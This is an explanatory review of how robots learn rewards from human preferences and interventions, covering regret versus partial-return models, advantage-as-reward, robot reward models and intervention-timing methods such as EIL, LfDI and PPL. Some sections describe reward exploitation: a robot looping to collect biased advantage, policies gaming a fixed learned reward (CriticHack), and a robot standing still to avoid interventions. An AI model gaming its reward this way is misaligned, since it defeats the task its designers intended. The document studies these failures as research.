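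People can still have the future in mind when they choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people changed their answers because they believed a system would learn from them, and sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm. But they were trying to shape the system's long-term behaviour, whereas a teacher who presses +1 to point at the bowl wants one particular action next.

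### Two ways to score a clip

Suppose the kitchen robot loses 1 point for every action until the cake is in the oven, with no discounting. With the flour on the counter, four actions remain, so the best total the robot can still get is −4. With the flour on the shelf, it is −5. In one clip the robot puts the flour away, and in the other it takes the bowl. Each clip lasts one action, so the robot loses 1 point in each.

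Most algorithms that learn from comparisons assume that people judge by partial return, which is the sum of the rewards inside the clip:

partial return = r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …

Both clips have a partial return of −1, so on this model people are equally likely to choose either.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose regret instead. If V* is the best total reward available from a given point, and each action has a predictable result, then

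regret = V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)]

Putting the flour away has a regret of −4 − (−1 − 5), or 2, because the robot has turned a four-action job into a six-action one. Taking the bowl has a regret of −4 − (−1 − 3), or 0.

Neither model expects people to be perfectly consistent. Both turn the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(first clip chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(first score − second score))

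The score is either the partial return or the negative of the regret. The bowl clip therefore has a 50% chance of being chosen under partial return and an 88% chance under regret.

In their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues use a similar example with two-step clips in a task where each step has a reward of −1. Both clips have a partial return of −2, but the first has a regret of 4 and the second a regret of 0. Suppose both start six steps from the goal. In the first clip, the robot moves directly away and ends up eight steps from the goal, so its regret is −6 − (−2 − 8), or 4. In the second, it moves towards the goal and ends up four steps away, so its regret is −6 − (−2 − 4), or 0. Under the regret model, people would choose the second clip 98% of the time.

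The 2022 paper compares two driving clips. In one, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Partial return favours the first clip, because the scrape lowers the reward in the second and the crash in the first happens after the clip ends.

The two models disagree because recordings stop before the task ends. When both clips start in the same place and run to the end of the task, the models agree, since there are no future outcomes left to consider.

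Whichever model the designer picks, the algorithm searches for the reward function that makes people's choices most probable. This is harder with regret, because V* changes with every new guess at the reward function, and the robot would have to solve the whole task again to find it. Knox and colleagues approximate V* by taking a set of ready-made policies and using the one that does best under the current guess.

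### Choosing between delivery vans

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compare clips of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, and either ended the task. Each move cost $1, or $2 on brick. A coin was worth $1 and a roadblock cost $1. Participants learned these amounts from instructions and by driving the van themselves. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most three moves long, and could answer "same" or "can't tell" instead of choosing a clip.

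The researchers began with 143 people. They removed 58 who did badly on a quiz about the rules and another 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 50 people and 1,812 choices. The exclusions removed almost two-thirds of the participants, but they probably didn't favour either model, since hitting a sheep is bad under both.

The researchers measured how well each model fit people's choices by its loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to those choices. A lower loss means a better fit. The last column below converts the loss back into a typical probability.

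| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Adjustable weights | 0.548 | 58% |

The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well, partly because the researchers deliberately included many pairs for which the models' predictions differ. A "same" answer also raises the loss of any model that predicts a clear winner.

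A more direct test looks only at pairs whose partial returns differed by the same amount. Among these, people more often chose the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more (correlation about 0.3, p < 0.0001). This is good evidence that people consider where a clip leads as well as what happens in it.

The model with adjustable weights has separate weights for the value at the start, the reward in the clip and the value at the end. If the reward has a weight of 1, regret requires −1 for the start and 1 for the end, while partial return requires 0 for both. The best-fitting weights were −0.53 for the start and 0.94 for the end. So people gave the end value almost the full weight that regret requires, but gave the start value only about half. If two vans both drive perfectly and one starts closer to the destination, these weights favour the closer one, even though both have a regret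 of 0.

### What choices can reveal about a reward function

Knox and colleagues also study how much a robot could learn from unlimited human choices covering every possible pair of clips. They prove that if people judge by regret, the reward function that best explains the choices leads to the same best behaviour as the one in people's heads. A clip has a regret of 0 only if every action in it is among the best available. The clips that no other clip beats therefore show which actions are best in every state.

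Partial return has no such guarantee. Suppose the kitchen robot earns 1 point per action instead of losing 1. Every two-action clip now totals 2 instead of −2, and the differences between clips stay the same, so people make the same choices. But the robot now earns the most by putting off finishing the cake for as long as possible. No number of comparisons between clips of equal length can distinguish these two reward functions.

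A gamble causes a different problem. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one is equally likely to earn 11 or lose 10. The risk is worth taking because it gains half a point on average, but if the prize were 9, it would lose half a point. Someone who always picks the clip with the higher partial return ranks the win first, the safe action second and the loss third in both cases, so their choices don't show whether the robot should gamble. If people are inconsistent, how often they make each choice gives some idea of the size of the prize, but a method that relies on people making the right kind of mistakes isn't very reassuring. Someone who judges by regret would rate the winning and losing gambles equally, and put both above the safe action only if the risk was worth taking.

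With clips of a single action, partial return also gives no information about the discount factor, because nothing in the clip comes later.

These proofs are about which kind of judgement would be more informative. They would hold even if nobody judged by regret.

### Better driving from the same choices

Knox and colleagues next used each model to learn reward functions from the human choices, then worked out the best way to drive under each reward function. With about 180 choices or more, both models always produced near-optimal driving, though the regret model usually did slightly better. With 18 to 90 choices, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often.

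Partial return did this well only because the researchers had collected extra data to help it. They first gathered 1,437 choices, all between clips of equal length. On a scale where 0 is random driving and 1 is the best possible, regret scored 0.999 on these choices and partial return scored −12.7. The researchers then added pairs in which one van finished sooner than the other. When they removed only the clips that ended early, partial return fell back to −12.7.

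The driving results are therefore weaker evidence about human psychology than they may seem. Partial return did badly on the first set mostly because the choices couldn't determine the reward per move, which would have been a problem even if people had judged by partial return. Partial return also did worse in simulation, where each model learned from choices it had generated itself. Regret led to near-optimal driving on 83 of 100 random grids after 30 choices, and partial return on 73. After 3,000 choices, the figures were 96 and 91.

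Each model also learned from choices simulated with the other. The partial return model did better on choices based on regret than the regret model did on choices based on partial return. If a designer doesn't know how people judge, wrongly assuming partial return might therefore do less harm than wrongly assuming regret.

### Using advantage as reward

The 2023 paper explains why this mistake can be fairly harmless. An algorithm that assumes partial return assigns each action a number so that the totals for each clip explain people's choices. If people judge by regret instead, the numbers that fit are the optimal advantages, because a clip's regret is the negative of the sum of its advantages. The algorithm therefore learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, which the designer then gives the robot as a reward. COACH also treats human feedback as advantage, but uses it to adjust the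 policy directly.

In the kitchen, taking the bowl has an advantage of 0 because it is the best action available. Putting the flour away has an advantage of −2. Taking the flour out again has an advantage of 0 because that is the best action when the flour is on the shelf. A robot that collects these numbers loses 2 points each time it puts the flour away and takes it out, so it has no reason to repeat the cycle.

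The same reasoning works for any task. The best action in every state scores exactly 0, and every other action scores less. The robot's total can never exceed 0, and it reaches 0 only if the robot chooses a best action every time. So using the exact optimal advantage as reward leads to the same best behaviour as the true reward, and the discount factor makes no difference.

Knox and colleagues ran Q-learning on 100 random grids and found that it learned faster from the approximate advantage than from the true reward. In the cake example, a robot given the true reward has to find out that putting the flour away wastes two actions, while the advantage shows this immediately. Simply choosing the action with the highest advantage is still quicker than learning from it this way.

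The same argument applies to chatbots. When Knox and colleagues were writing, companies trained systems such as ChatGPT on people's choices between replies, and treated each reply as if the conversation ended there. This is odd if the choices reflect reward, because a reply can affect the rest of a conversation. If they reflect advantage, the person has already accounted for those effects.

### When the approximation is off

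When clips are the same length, adding the same number to every action doesn't change people's predicted choices, so the algorithm cannot detect this kind of error. The table shows what happens in the kitchen if every number is 1.5 too high or too low.

| | Exact advantage | 1.5 too high | 1.5 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bowl | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Put the flour away | −2 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
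| Take the flour out | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Put it away and take it out again | −2 | 1 | −5 |

In the middle column, moving the flour back and forth has become a positive loop, which earns 1 point per round for as long as the robot repeats it. Finishing the cake earns 1.5 points for each of four actions, or 6 in total, and then the rewards stop. Without discounting, the robot therefore keeps moving the flour and never bakes the cake.

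If the numbers are too low, the robot tries to finish too soon. Suppose ruining the cake also ends the task and has an exact advantage of −4. With the error, ruining it at once loses 5.5 points, while baking it properly loses 6. A robot that takes the highest-scoring action in each state avoids both problems, because adding the same amount to every action doesn't change their order.

Both papers address this by including clips that continue after the task has ended and fixing the reward for each of those empty steps at 0. One three-step clip might show the robot putting the cake in the oven and then two empty steps, while another shows three ordinary actions. An error of 1.5 per action then adds 1.5 to the first clip's total and 4.5 to the second's. That changes the predicted choice between them, so people's real choices can help correct the error. On 30 random grids, Knox and colleagues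 found that this remedy moved the highest number in each state closer to 0, though not all the way.

They also tried subtracting the highest number in each state from all the numbers there, so that the highest becomes 0. This worked on 90 small grids, but they advise against it. If people do judge by partial return, the numbers are real rewards, and the subtraction could change which behaviour is best. Using the empty steps also assumes that people think nothing of value happens once the task is over. Knox and colleagues doubted in 2022 that this would always hold, since finishing one job may free a robot to start another.

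To see how often errors matter, Knox and colleagues made 1,080 comparisons between a robot that collected the learned advantages as reward and one that took the highest-scoring action. Both did equally well in 1,005 of them. In 73 of the other 75, whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total explained which robot did better. They conclude that confusing advantage with reward is "not particularly harmful" if designers deal with this problem. But the test grids had at most ten squares, and the simulated people judged by regret. The researchers also couldn't predict when a loop's total would be positive, and they warn designers not to simply trust partial return.

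Even exact advantages have a drawback that these tests don't measure. If someone moves the oven, a rule that subtracts 1 point for each action still holds, and the robot can use it to plan a new route. The old advantages only describe which actions were best before the move.

### People who misjudge where a clip leads

Regret assumes that a person can tell good behaviour from bad, which requires some idea of the best the robot could do. A teacher who doesn't know the recipe might think putting the flour away is good tidying and choose that clip every time. More comparisons from the same teacher would only reinforce the mistake. Knox and colleagues designed the delivery grid so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route usually wasn't, and regret still fitted people's choices better than partial return did. However, their participants knew what everything was worth in dollars and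 had practised driving.

The designer could instead show people what happened after the clip, so they don't have to predict it. But what happened next depends on the robot's later actions. If the robot takes the bowl and then drops the eggs, a person who sees both may rate the choice of bowl lower because of the drop.

Luck makes "where it leads" ambiguous as well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a van that enters a tunnel and comes out of another one at random, possibly on top of a sheep. If entering the tunnel was the best decision, its regret is 0 wherever the van comes out. Someone could also judge by how the van's prospects actually changed:

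change in expected return = partial return + V*(end) − V*(start)

This measure counts the sheep against the van even if the decision was sensible. When there are no chance events, it equals regret with the sign reversed. The delivery task in the 2022 experiment had none, so we can't tell from it whether people were judging the van's decisions or its change in fortunes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also mention a related 2024 model by Marklund and Van Roy, which doesn't require people to calculate prospects from the best possible policy.

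### Training people to judge as the algorithm expects

A designer who can't find a model that fits how people choose can try to get people to choose the way a model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways of doing this. Across their experiments, they tried to get people to base their choices on partial return, regret or change in expected return. They wanted to change how people turned their goals into choices, without changing the goals.

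In one experiment, people saw each clip's partial return or regret beside it, and their choices closely followed the intended model. This is only a proof of concept, because a designer who could calculate those numbers would already know the reward function and wouldn't need human feedback.

In another, they taught people to apply one of these two measures, which also worked well for both. But in a follow-up, when people had to apply what they had learned to a new task, the training had no effect for one of the measures. The researchers suspect that the training had tired people out. If so, a designer may have to train people separately for each task, which would make the method much less attractive.

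The simplest approach was to change only the wording of the question. This moved people towards the intended model, but the effect was statistically significant only for some models in some settings.

If training can push people towards either model, the 2022 result may depend partly on how the researchers prepared their participants. They told participants that the goal was the best financial outcome for the van, which might have encouraged them to think beyond the end of each clip. A fairer test of what people do naturally would teach them the rules without stressing the final total.

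### What robot reward models produce in 2026

Many robots now get their rewards from a large pretrained network that evaluates video against an instruction such as "bake a cake". In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), Liang, Lin and colleagues survey 114 of these methods and group them by what their outputs represent. Some evaluate what has happened, some estimate what is still to come, and others produce several kinds of output at once.

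| Output | Question | What should change when the robot puts the flour away |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Is the cake in the oven? | Nothing, since the answer is still no |
| Progress | How much of the job is done? | The score should fall |
| Comparison | Was the kitchen better before or after? | The answer should be "before" |
| Value | How long will it take, or how much reward is still to come? | The time left should rise and the expected reward should usually fall |

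RoboReward grades a finished attempt from 1 to 5. ProcVLM lists the remaining actions and uses the list to estimate progress on a scale from 0 to 1, so even a measure of what the robot has done can depend on a forecast. RynnValue predicts how many seconds remain until completion. Robometer estimates progress and success, and chooses between two recordings.

A designer can't use these outputs interchangeably. Suppose the kitchen robot receives its progress score as a reward after every action. If the score is 0.8 just before the cake goes into the oven, the robot can collect about 0.8 per action by staying at that stage and never finishing. If the reward is instead the change in progress, the robot gains nothing from a loop, because the rises and falls cancel out. Robo-Dopamine takes the second approach, scoring the change between before and after pictures from −1 to 1. This resembles the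 part of regret that partial return leaves out, the difference between a clip's prospects at the start and at the end.

Unlike V*, scores of future reward usually predict what a particular policy will achieve, which may be far from the best possible. If that policy is good at recovering from mistakes, putting the flour away hardly lowers the expected reward. The correct value for a video can therefore depend on which policy continues from it.

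Liang and colleagues tested 27 of these evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best ones ranked finished attempts well enough to choose between them or filter out bad ones. Their moment-by-moment scores were less reliable, and tracked the time elapsed in the video more closely than the state of the task. This is a natural mistake for a model that has learned mainly from successful demonstrations, where the task is nearly always closer to done as time passes. In the kitchen, such a model might raise the score as the flour goes back on the shelf. The version of Robo-Dopamine that they tested detected fewer than half of the moments when progress was lost. None of the 27 indicated when the camera had missed the part of the scene that mattered.

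How much these errors matter depends on what the robot does with the scores. To choose the best of several finished attempts, it only needs the scores to be in the right order. Training a policy to maximise the scores is riskier, because the policy can learn to exploit the errors. Liang and colleagues cite a benchmark called CriticHack, in which training against a fixed learned reward made robots succeed more often but also handle the wrong object more often.

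## What does the timing of a human intervention say about the robot's motion?

People who supervise a robot often take over the controls or grab its arm when they don't like what it is doing, then let go once the problem is over. This gives the robot more to learn from than a button press, because it shows it what to do. But the robot still has to work out which moment the person objected to.

Suppose the kitchen robot has just put the flour away and is starting to reach for the eggs. The teacher takes hold of its arm and guides it to the bowl. The robot could draw three conclusions:

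- Putting the flour away was a mistake.
- Reaching for the eggs would have been a mistake.
- Taking the bowl is right.

All three are true here, so the robot avoids the error it made when the teacher pressed +1. But suppose the robot had correctly taken out the flour before it started reaching for the eggs. The teacher would step in at the same moment and make the same movement. If the robot took the intervention as a correction of its last completed action, it would learn to leave the flour on the shelf.

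### Blaming the moments before a takeover

*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), that does treat whatever the robot did just before an intervention as a mistake. EIL assumes that the person has a range of acceptable behaviour in mind, leaves the robot alone while it stays inside that range, even if they would have done the job differently, and takes over as soon as it leaves.

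EIL labels the last stretch of the robot's motion before a takeover as bad and everything earlier as good enough. The designer chooses how long the bad stretch is. The robot then copies what the person does after taking over. The designer can also mark the start of the person's own motion as bad, because someone who catches a falling bowl is doing the right thing in a situation the robot should have avoided.

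The robot learns a cost Q(s, a) for each action and takes the cheapest one. If B is the boundary between good enough and bad, training applies these penalties:

- for a good-enough action, max(0, Q(s, a) − B)
- for a bad action, max(0, B − Q(s, a))
- for an action the person demonstrated, the sum of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) over every alternative a′

Any action with a cost at or below B is acceptable and brings no penalty, so the robot doesn't have to decide which acceptable action is best. EIL also treats the teacher's silence as mild approval, whereas TAMER learns nothing from it.

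An earlier method, HG-DAgger, learns only from what the person does after taking over. Spencer and colleagues argue that it therefore teaches a robot to recover from trouble but not to avoid it. In their tests on a real and a simulated car, EIL learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute of driving.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) points out, however, that many kinds of behaviour may avoid interventions, and only some of them complete the task. If the teacher steps in only to prevent spills, a kitchen robot can avoid every intervention by standing still. EIL is partly protected against this because it also copies the person's actions.

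### When the teacher reacts late

Suppose the kitchen robot takes 20 steps to carry a bowl of batter across the room, and the bowl starts to tilt at step 8. The teacher is looking at the oven and grabs the bowl only after step 20, just before the batter spills. If the designer has set EIL to label the last five steps as bad, it counts steps 8 to 15 as good enough, even though the bowl was tilting. If the designer has set it to label the last 15, it also labels steps 6 and 7 as bad, when the bowl was still level. The robot can learn from the rescue how to save a tilting bowl, but not how to carry it properly.

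Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, try to work out which moments in a long window deserve the blame. They assume that the person adds up the robot's errors over the last w steps and takes over when the total exceeds a threshold α:

cost at step t − w + … + cost at step t > α

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each step it takes with a tilting bowl, and a teacher takes over when the total loss exceeds a threshold. A teacher with a threshold of 3 takes over on the fourth such step, and a distracted teacher with a threshold of 8 takes over on the ninth. Dropping the bowl might lose the robot 10 points at once, and both teachers would react immediately.

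The robot isn't given these costs, but it can learn about them by comparing stretches of motion. Suppose the teacher's threshold was 3 when they interrupted a tilting stretch, and 2 when they let a level stretch pass. The tilting stretch must have cost more than 3 and the level stretch no more than 2, so the tilting stretch was worse. If the threshold during the level stretch had been 4 instead, that stretch could have cost anything up to 4, and the robot couldn't determine which stretch was worse.

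Zhu and colleagues call their method Learning from Delayed Intervention, or LfDI. It fits a cost function c to these comparisons, using the same formula that turns differences between clips into probabilities. Comparisons alone don't determine the costs well enough, so the method also takes an expert's action a*, adds a random error ε to it, and trains c to predict the size of that error. The full loss for the cost function is

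β × comparison loss + [c(s, a* + ε) − ‖ε‖]² + λ‖θ‖²

where β and λ are weights the designer chooses and θ stands for the parameters of c. The robot then learns a policy π by minimising

c(s, π(s))² + ‖π(s) − a*‖² + a similar penalty on its own parameters.

The imitation term applies only where an expert acted, but the cost term applies everywhere, so the robot can learn to keep the bowl level at step 8 even though no expert demonstrated it there.

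### How much delay matters

Zhu and colleagues had human experts supervise simulated cars on a busy highway, at a roundabout and at an intersection. A run ended early if the car hit another vehicle, left the road or drove on the wrong side. The researchers compared LfDI with HG-DAgger, EIL and a method that learns from people's choices between clips.

| | Highway: distance | Highway: ended early | Roundabout: completed | Roundabout: ended early | Intersection: completed | Intersection: ended early |
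|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 928 | 34% | 72% | 24% | 51% | 40% |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% | 61% | 36% | 52% | 45% |
| EIL | 130 | 100% | 61% | 30% | 48% | 44% |
| Choices between clips | 513 | 83% | 65% | 32% | 51% | 46% |

LfDI's advantage was biggest on the highway, where it also had the most data (more than 2,200 interventions). At the intersection it made the car safer but no more likely to complete the turn, partly because other cars crashed into each other and blocked the road.

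EIL's results here are weak evidence about the original method, because Zhu and colleagues changed its labels. They found that the usual ones worked badly with late interventions, so they labelled as good only the states more than 30 steps before a takeover. LfDI also learned from extra runs that nobody supervised, in which it automatically counted each crash as a very late intervention. Without those runs, 50% of its highway attempts ended early, still far better than 85%.

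The clearest evidence that delay itself does harm comes from a simulated humanoid. It was too difficult for people to control, so a program with known costs played the expert. When Zhu and colleagues trained HG-DAgger on equal amounts of data, its average reward fell from 4,165 with short delays to 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones. On the long-delay data, LfDI scored 3,863, but learning from choices between clips did nearly as well, at 3,739.

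LfDI depends on experts reporting their own delay. After each takeover on the road, the expert rated the situation from 1 to 4. A 1 meant a minor mistake, a 2 usually meant a crash within ten steps if nobody acted, a 3 meant only immediate action could help, and a 4 meant it was too late. The researchers had also told the experts roughly how much delay to aim for. When the researchers used these target delays instead of the ratings, the share of highway runs that ended early rose from 34% to 58%.

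The ratings measure delay imperfectly. An alert expert can still face a critical situation if the car swerves without warning, and a distracted one may not know when the trouble began. Ratings of 2 and 3 also depend on what would have happened next, but the trigger rule adds up only past errors. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many experts took part, so it is hard to know how well other people would rate themselves.

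### A push before anything has gone wrong

Now suppose the robot is carrying the bowl along a short path that passes close to the hot oven, and the teacher pushes its arm to one side before it gets there. The push is feedback on the rest of the path. The robot has done nothing wrong yet, so it would be a mistake to blame its last few steps.

Bajcsy and colleagues (2017) and Losey and colleagues (2022) developed methods for learning from pushes like this. According to *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, these methods treat a push as a deliberate action that reveals what the person wants. The robot updates its estimate of the person's objective during the task, which is a form of reward inference.

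Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* that such methods usually describe the objective as a weighted sum of features, such as closeness to the goal, distance from obstacles and smoothness. In the kitchen, the robot might minimise the path's length in centimetres plus a penalty for each second near the oven. If the planned path is 60 cm long with three seconds near the oven, and the teacher's push produces an 80 cm path that avoids it, the teacher must think each second near the oven is worse than about 6.7 cm of extra travel. The robot can use this to plan the rest of the path and to carry the tray more safely later.

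The robot shouldn't treat the new path as perfect, because pushing takes effort and people may stop when the path is good enough. The methods therefore assume that people trade precision against effort. Wang and colleagues tested this by having people correct a robot arm by hand. Those who put in more effort tended to make more precise corrections, though the relationship was weak.

A robot can also learn the wrong lesson if it has no feature for what the person cares about. If the teacher pushes the arm away from a sleeping cat, a robot that knows only about path length and ovens may conclude that the teacher likes long paths. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* also describes work by Bobu and colleagues, in which the robot gives less weight to corrections it cannot explain well.

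### Applying a correction to places the robot hasn't reached

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses an intervention to teach the robot about situations it hasn't entered. The method, PPL, predicts where the robot will go if it repeats its current action for the next ten steps, or about one second. It shows this path to the person, who can take over before anything goes wrong.

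When the person does take over, PPL records the robot's action and the person's action. It assumes that the person would prefer their own action at the current position and also at the next L positions on the predicted path. If the teacher steers the kitchen robot left as it heads straight for the oven door, PPL teaches it to prefer left over straight ahead both here and at several points closer to the door. It learns from each of these pairs by reducing

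−log σ(β log π(a⁺ | s) − β log π(a⁻ | s))

where a⁺ is the person's action, a⁻ is the robot's, β is a small constant and σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^−x). The loss falls as the person's action becomes more probable relative to the robot's. A second term has the robot imitate the person in the situations where the person really acted.

The designer has to choose L. If it is too small, the robot learns little about the dangerous places it was heading for. If it is too large, the copied correction stops making sense, because turning left may be right now but could knock the bowl off the counter four steps later. Cai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the gap between the person's performance and the robot's is at most on the order of

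√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

Here ε measures how imperfectly the robot has learned from the pairs, δ_pref measures how far the pairs differ from what the person would do at those positions, and δ_dist measures how far the positions differ from those the robot visits. Increasing L reduces δ_dist but raises δ_pref. In the driving tests, an L of 4 worked best.

Five university students trained simulated cars with PPL. People controlled the cars for 29% of the 10,000 training steps, and the cars then succeeded in 76% of test drives. With the next best method, people controlled 49% of the training steps, and the cars succeeded in 46% of test drives.

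In tests with a program in place of the human driver, the full method succeeded in 81% of drives. A version that imitated the expert without learning from the pairs succeeded in 42%, and one that copied the expert's action at the predicted positions but ignored the action to avoid succeeded in 36%. The robot therefore benefits from learning what the person was trying to prevent as well as what they did.

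Cai and colleagues showed participants the predicted path and told them to take over only if it looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted. The study's design therefore tied interventions to future motion, much as Nexi tied feedback to its next action by announcing it. The results don't show that people naturally intervene because of what is coming, and all the tests took place in simulation.

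### When the correction itself is wrong

PPL assumes that the person always knows the best action and carries it out accurately. *Q-OIL* (2026) provides evidence against this. Its eight participants, who knew how to control robots remotely, supervised a simulated robot as it learned three tasks. Depending on the participant and task, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections.

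*RLIF* (2023) notes that a person may correctly recognise that a robot is choosing poor actions without being skilled enough to do the task themselves. For example, a teacher with shaky hands might see that the robot is about to spill the batter, then spill it after taking over. The robot should learn to avoid the actions that led to the takeover without copying what the teacher did next.

### What makes people step in?

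The participants in *Q-OIL* tended to take over when the robot had stopped making progress. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) is based on the similar idea that people step in when a robot struggles to enter a bottleneck, such as a step that requires careful alignment, and return control once it is through. The moment they return control is therefore useful too, because it suggests that the difficult part is over.

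Other methods assume that people respond to how good the robot's actions are. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) models when people intervene and also learns from the moments when they don't. In its model, the more a correction would improve the expected reward, the more likely a person is to make it.

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* tests whether this kind of explanation is enough. It uses data from 120 people who watched a robot arm put coloured shapes into matching holes and could grab the arm whenever they liked. They believed the arm was learning from them, but it was following paths the researchers had planned. Participants corrected the arm in 3,585 of the 7,435 attempts.

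The researchers trained a neural network to predict when people would step in, using seven features of the robot's motion:

- whether it was moving in the direction of a smooth path to the goal
- how far it was from where that smooth path would take it next
- whether it was heading straight for the goal
- whether it had changed direction since the last moment
- how clearly its motion showed where it was going
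- how far it was from the goal
- whether its latest movement had made the total path longer than necessary

A network with all seven features predicted corrections better than one with only the efficiency feature. Removing efficiency from the full set made most of the predictions worse. Removing the distance to the goal made them better, except when the data included the very latest corrections. The researchers suggest that people pay more attention to whether the robot is moving as expected than to how far it has left to go.

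This helps to explain what prompts a correction, but not whether people were reacting to the robot's motion or anticipating it. The network received the robot's whole planned path, including the part the robot would have travelled after the person grabbed it. A sharp turn towards the wrong hole could therefore help the network predict a correction whether the person waited for the turn or anticipated it.

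### Guessing the goal before the correction is over

If people intervene for predictable reasons, a robot can use the timing to work out what they want. Suppose the kitchen robot is moving towards the tray when the teacher grabs its arm. A teacher who wanted the tray would have had little reason to step in, so the goal is more likely to be the bowl or the spoon. The direction of the teacher's first movement may then help the robot decide between them.

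The researchers combined the two kinds of evidence with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | time, place) ∝ P(time | goal) × P(place | goal)

Suppose the timing makes the bowl and the spoon equally likely, each four times as likely as the tray, while the place where the teacher grabs the arm and the direction of the first movement make the bowl and the tray equally likely, each four times as likely as the spoon. Either clue alone gives the bowl a 44% chance, and both together raise it to 67%. In the experiments, the researchers gave timing more weight by raising its probability to the power of 0.8 and the place probability to the power of 0.2. In this example, that would lower the bowl's chance to 48%.

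The formula assumes that the time and place of a correction are independent once the goal and the robot's path are known. This was roughly true for grasp position in the two directions along the board, where the correlations with timing were only 0.09 and 0.04. The correlation between timing and grasp height was −0.60, because the arm was lower when corrections came late. The researchers thought this mattered little, since all the holes were at the same height.

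They compared guesses based on time, on place and on both by measuring how closely each matched the true range of successful positions. When the robot used only the start of a correction, combining time and place worked best for corrections made in the first 90% of the path. With later corrections included, place alone did better. Many people waited to grab the arm until it was almost at a hole, so where they grabbed it already showed which hole they wanted.

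When the robot could use the place where people let go, adding timing didn't help it find the exact position of the goal. People usually let go very close to the right hole, so timing could add little. Timing might be more useful in a task where the end of a correction doesn't reveal the goal so directly.

### A capable robot gets corrected sooner

The timing of a correction depends on more than the robot's error. Wang and colleagues found that people correct the same error at different points with different robots. They had 60 people supervise the shape-sorting arm for 64 attempts each. The arm was set to succeed in 75% of attempts for half the participants and 25% for the other half. Both groups saw the same kinds of failure.

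Wang and colleagues found that people corrected a robot sooner when its motion made its destination clear early on. They had expected people to trust that robot more and correct it later. People stepped in after 13.6 seconds on average, with 16% of the path left, compared with 14.8 seconds and 4% when the destination was less clear. Similarly, people corrected the robot sooner when it took short, efficient paths. The analysis treated each correction as independent even when the same person made many of them, so it may overstate how certain these differences are.

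The researchers suggest that people expect more of a capable robot and step in as soon as something seems wrong, but wait longer before correcting a clumsy one. A robot that interprets an early correction as a sign of a serious error could therefore misjudge its own behaviour as it improves.

The finding also conflicts with Zhu and colleagues' assumption that people become less attentive as a robot gets better, which led them to raise the target delay during training. Both could be right, since a person who has watched a car improve for an hour may relax more than someone meeting a capable robot for the first time. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, left the effects of trust and of differences between experts for later work.

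The robot's ability also affects how much it can learn from silence. People did not correct 11.3% of the worse robot's planned failures, but missed only 2.8% of the better robot's. They also needlessly corrected 9.8% of the better robot's planned successes, compared with 2.0% of the worse one's.

Wang and colleagues report that 7.1% of the better robot's uncorrected attempts were planned failures, compared with 4.1% of the worse robot's, and conclude that silence is a less reliable sign of approval when the robot is capable. These figures are hard to reconcile with the reported rates of missed corrections. The worse robot planned to fail in 48 of 64 attempts, so if people missed 11.3% of those failures, about 26% of its uncorrected attempts should have been failures. The same calculation gives about 1% for the better robot. If the rates of missed corrections are right, a method such as EIL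 would wrongly label about a quarter of the worse robot's uncorrected attempts as good enough.

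## Can a robot infer which reading a teacher intends?

A second button or a spoken announcement makes the teacher's meaning clear by changing how the teacher and robot communicate. A robot with only one button can instead treat the meaning of each press as unknown and infer it together with the goal. Evidence about the goal then helps the robot interpret the press, and vice versa. For example, if the robot already has evidence that the teacher wants a cake, a +1 just after it puts the flour back on the shelf probably isn't praise.

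### One press and two possible goals

The numbers in this example are invented. The kitchen robot assigns equal probability to baking and tidying as the teacher's goal. For baking, putting the flour back is bad and taking the bowl is good. For tidying, the reverse is true. The teacher sends +1 with probability 0.9 if the action they have in mind is good and 0.1 if it is bad. The robot puts the flour back and receives a +1.

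If the robot reads every signal as retrospective, the probability of baking falls from 0.5 to

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.10

Now suppose that 40% of this teacher's signals are guidance, and that any guidance at this moment would be about the bowl. There are four ways the +1 could have come about:

| Goal | What the +1 is about | Probability of this and a +1 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
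| Baking | Putting the flour back | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Baking | Taking the bowl | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Tidying | Putting the flour back | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Tidying | Taking the bowl | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.04 |

The two baking rows add up to 0.42. The robot should still treat tidying as slightly more likely, but it has no grounds for being 90% sure.

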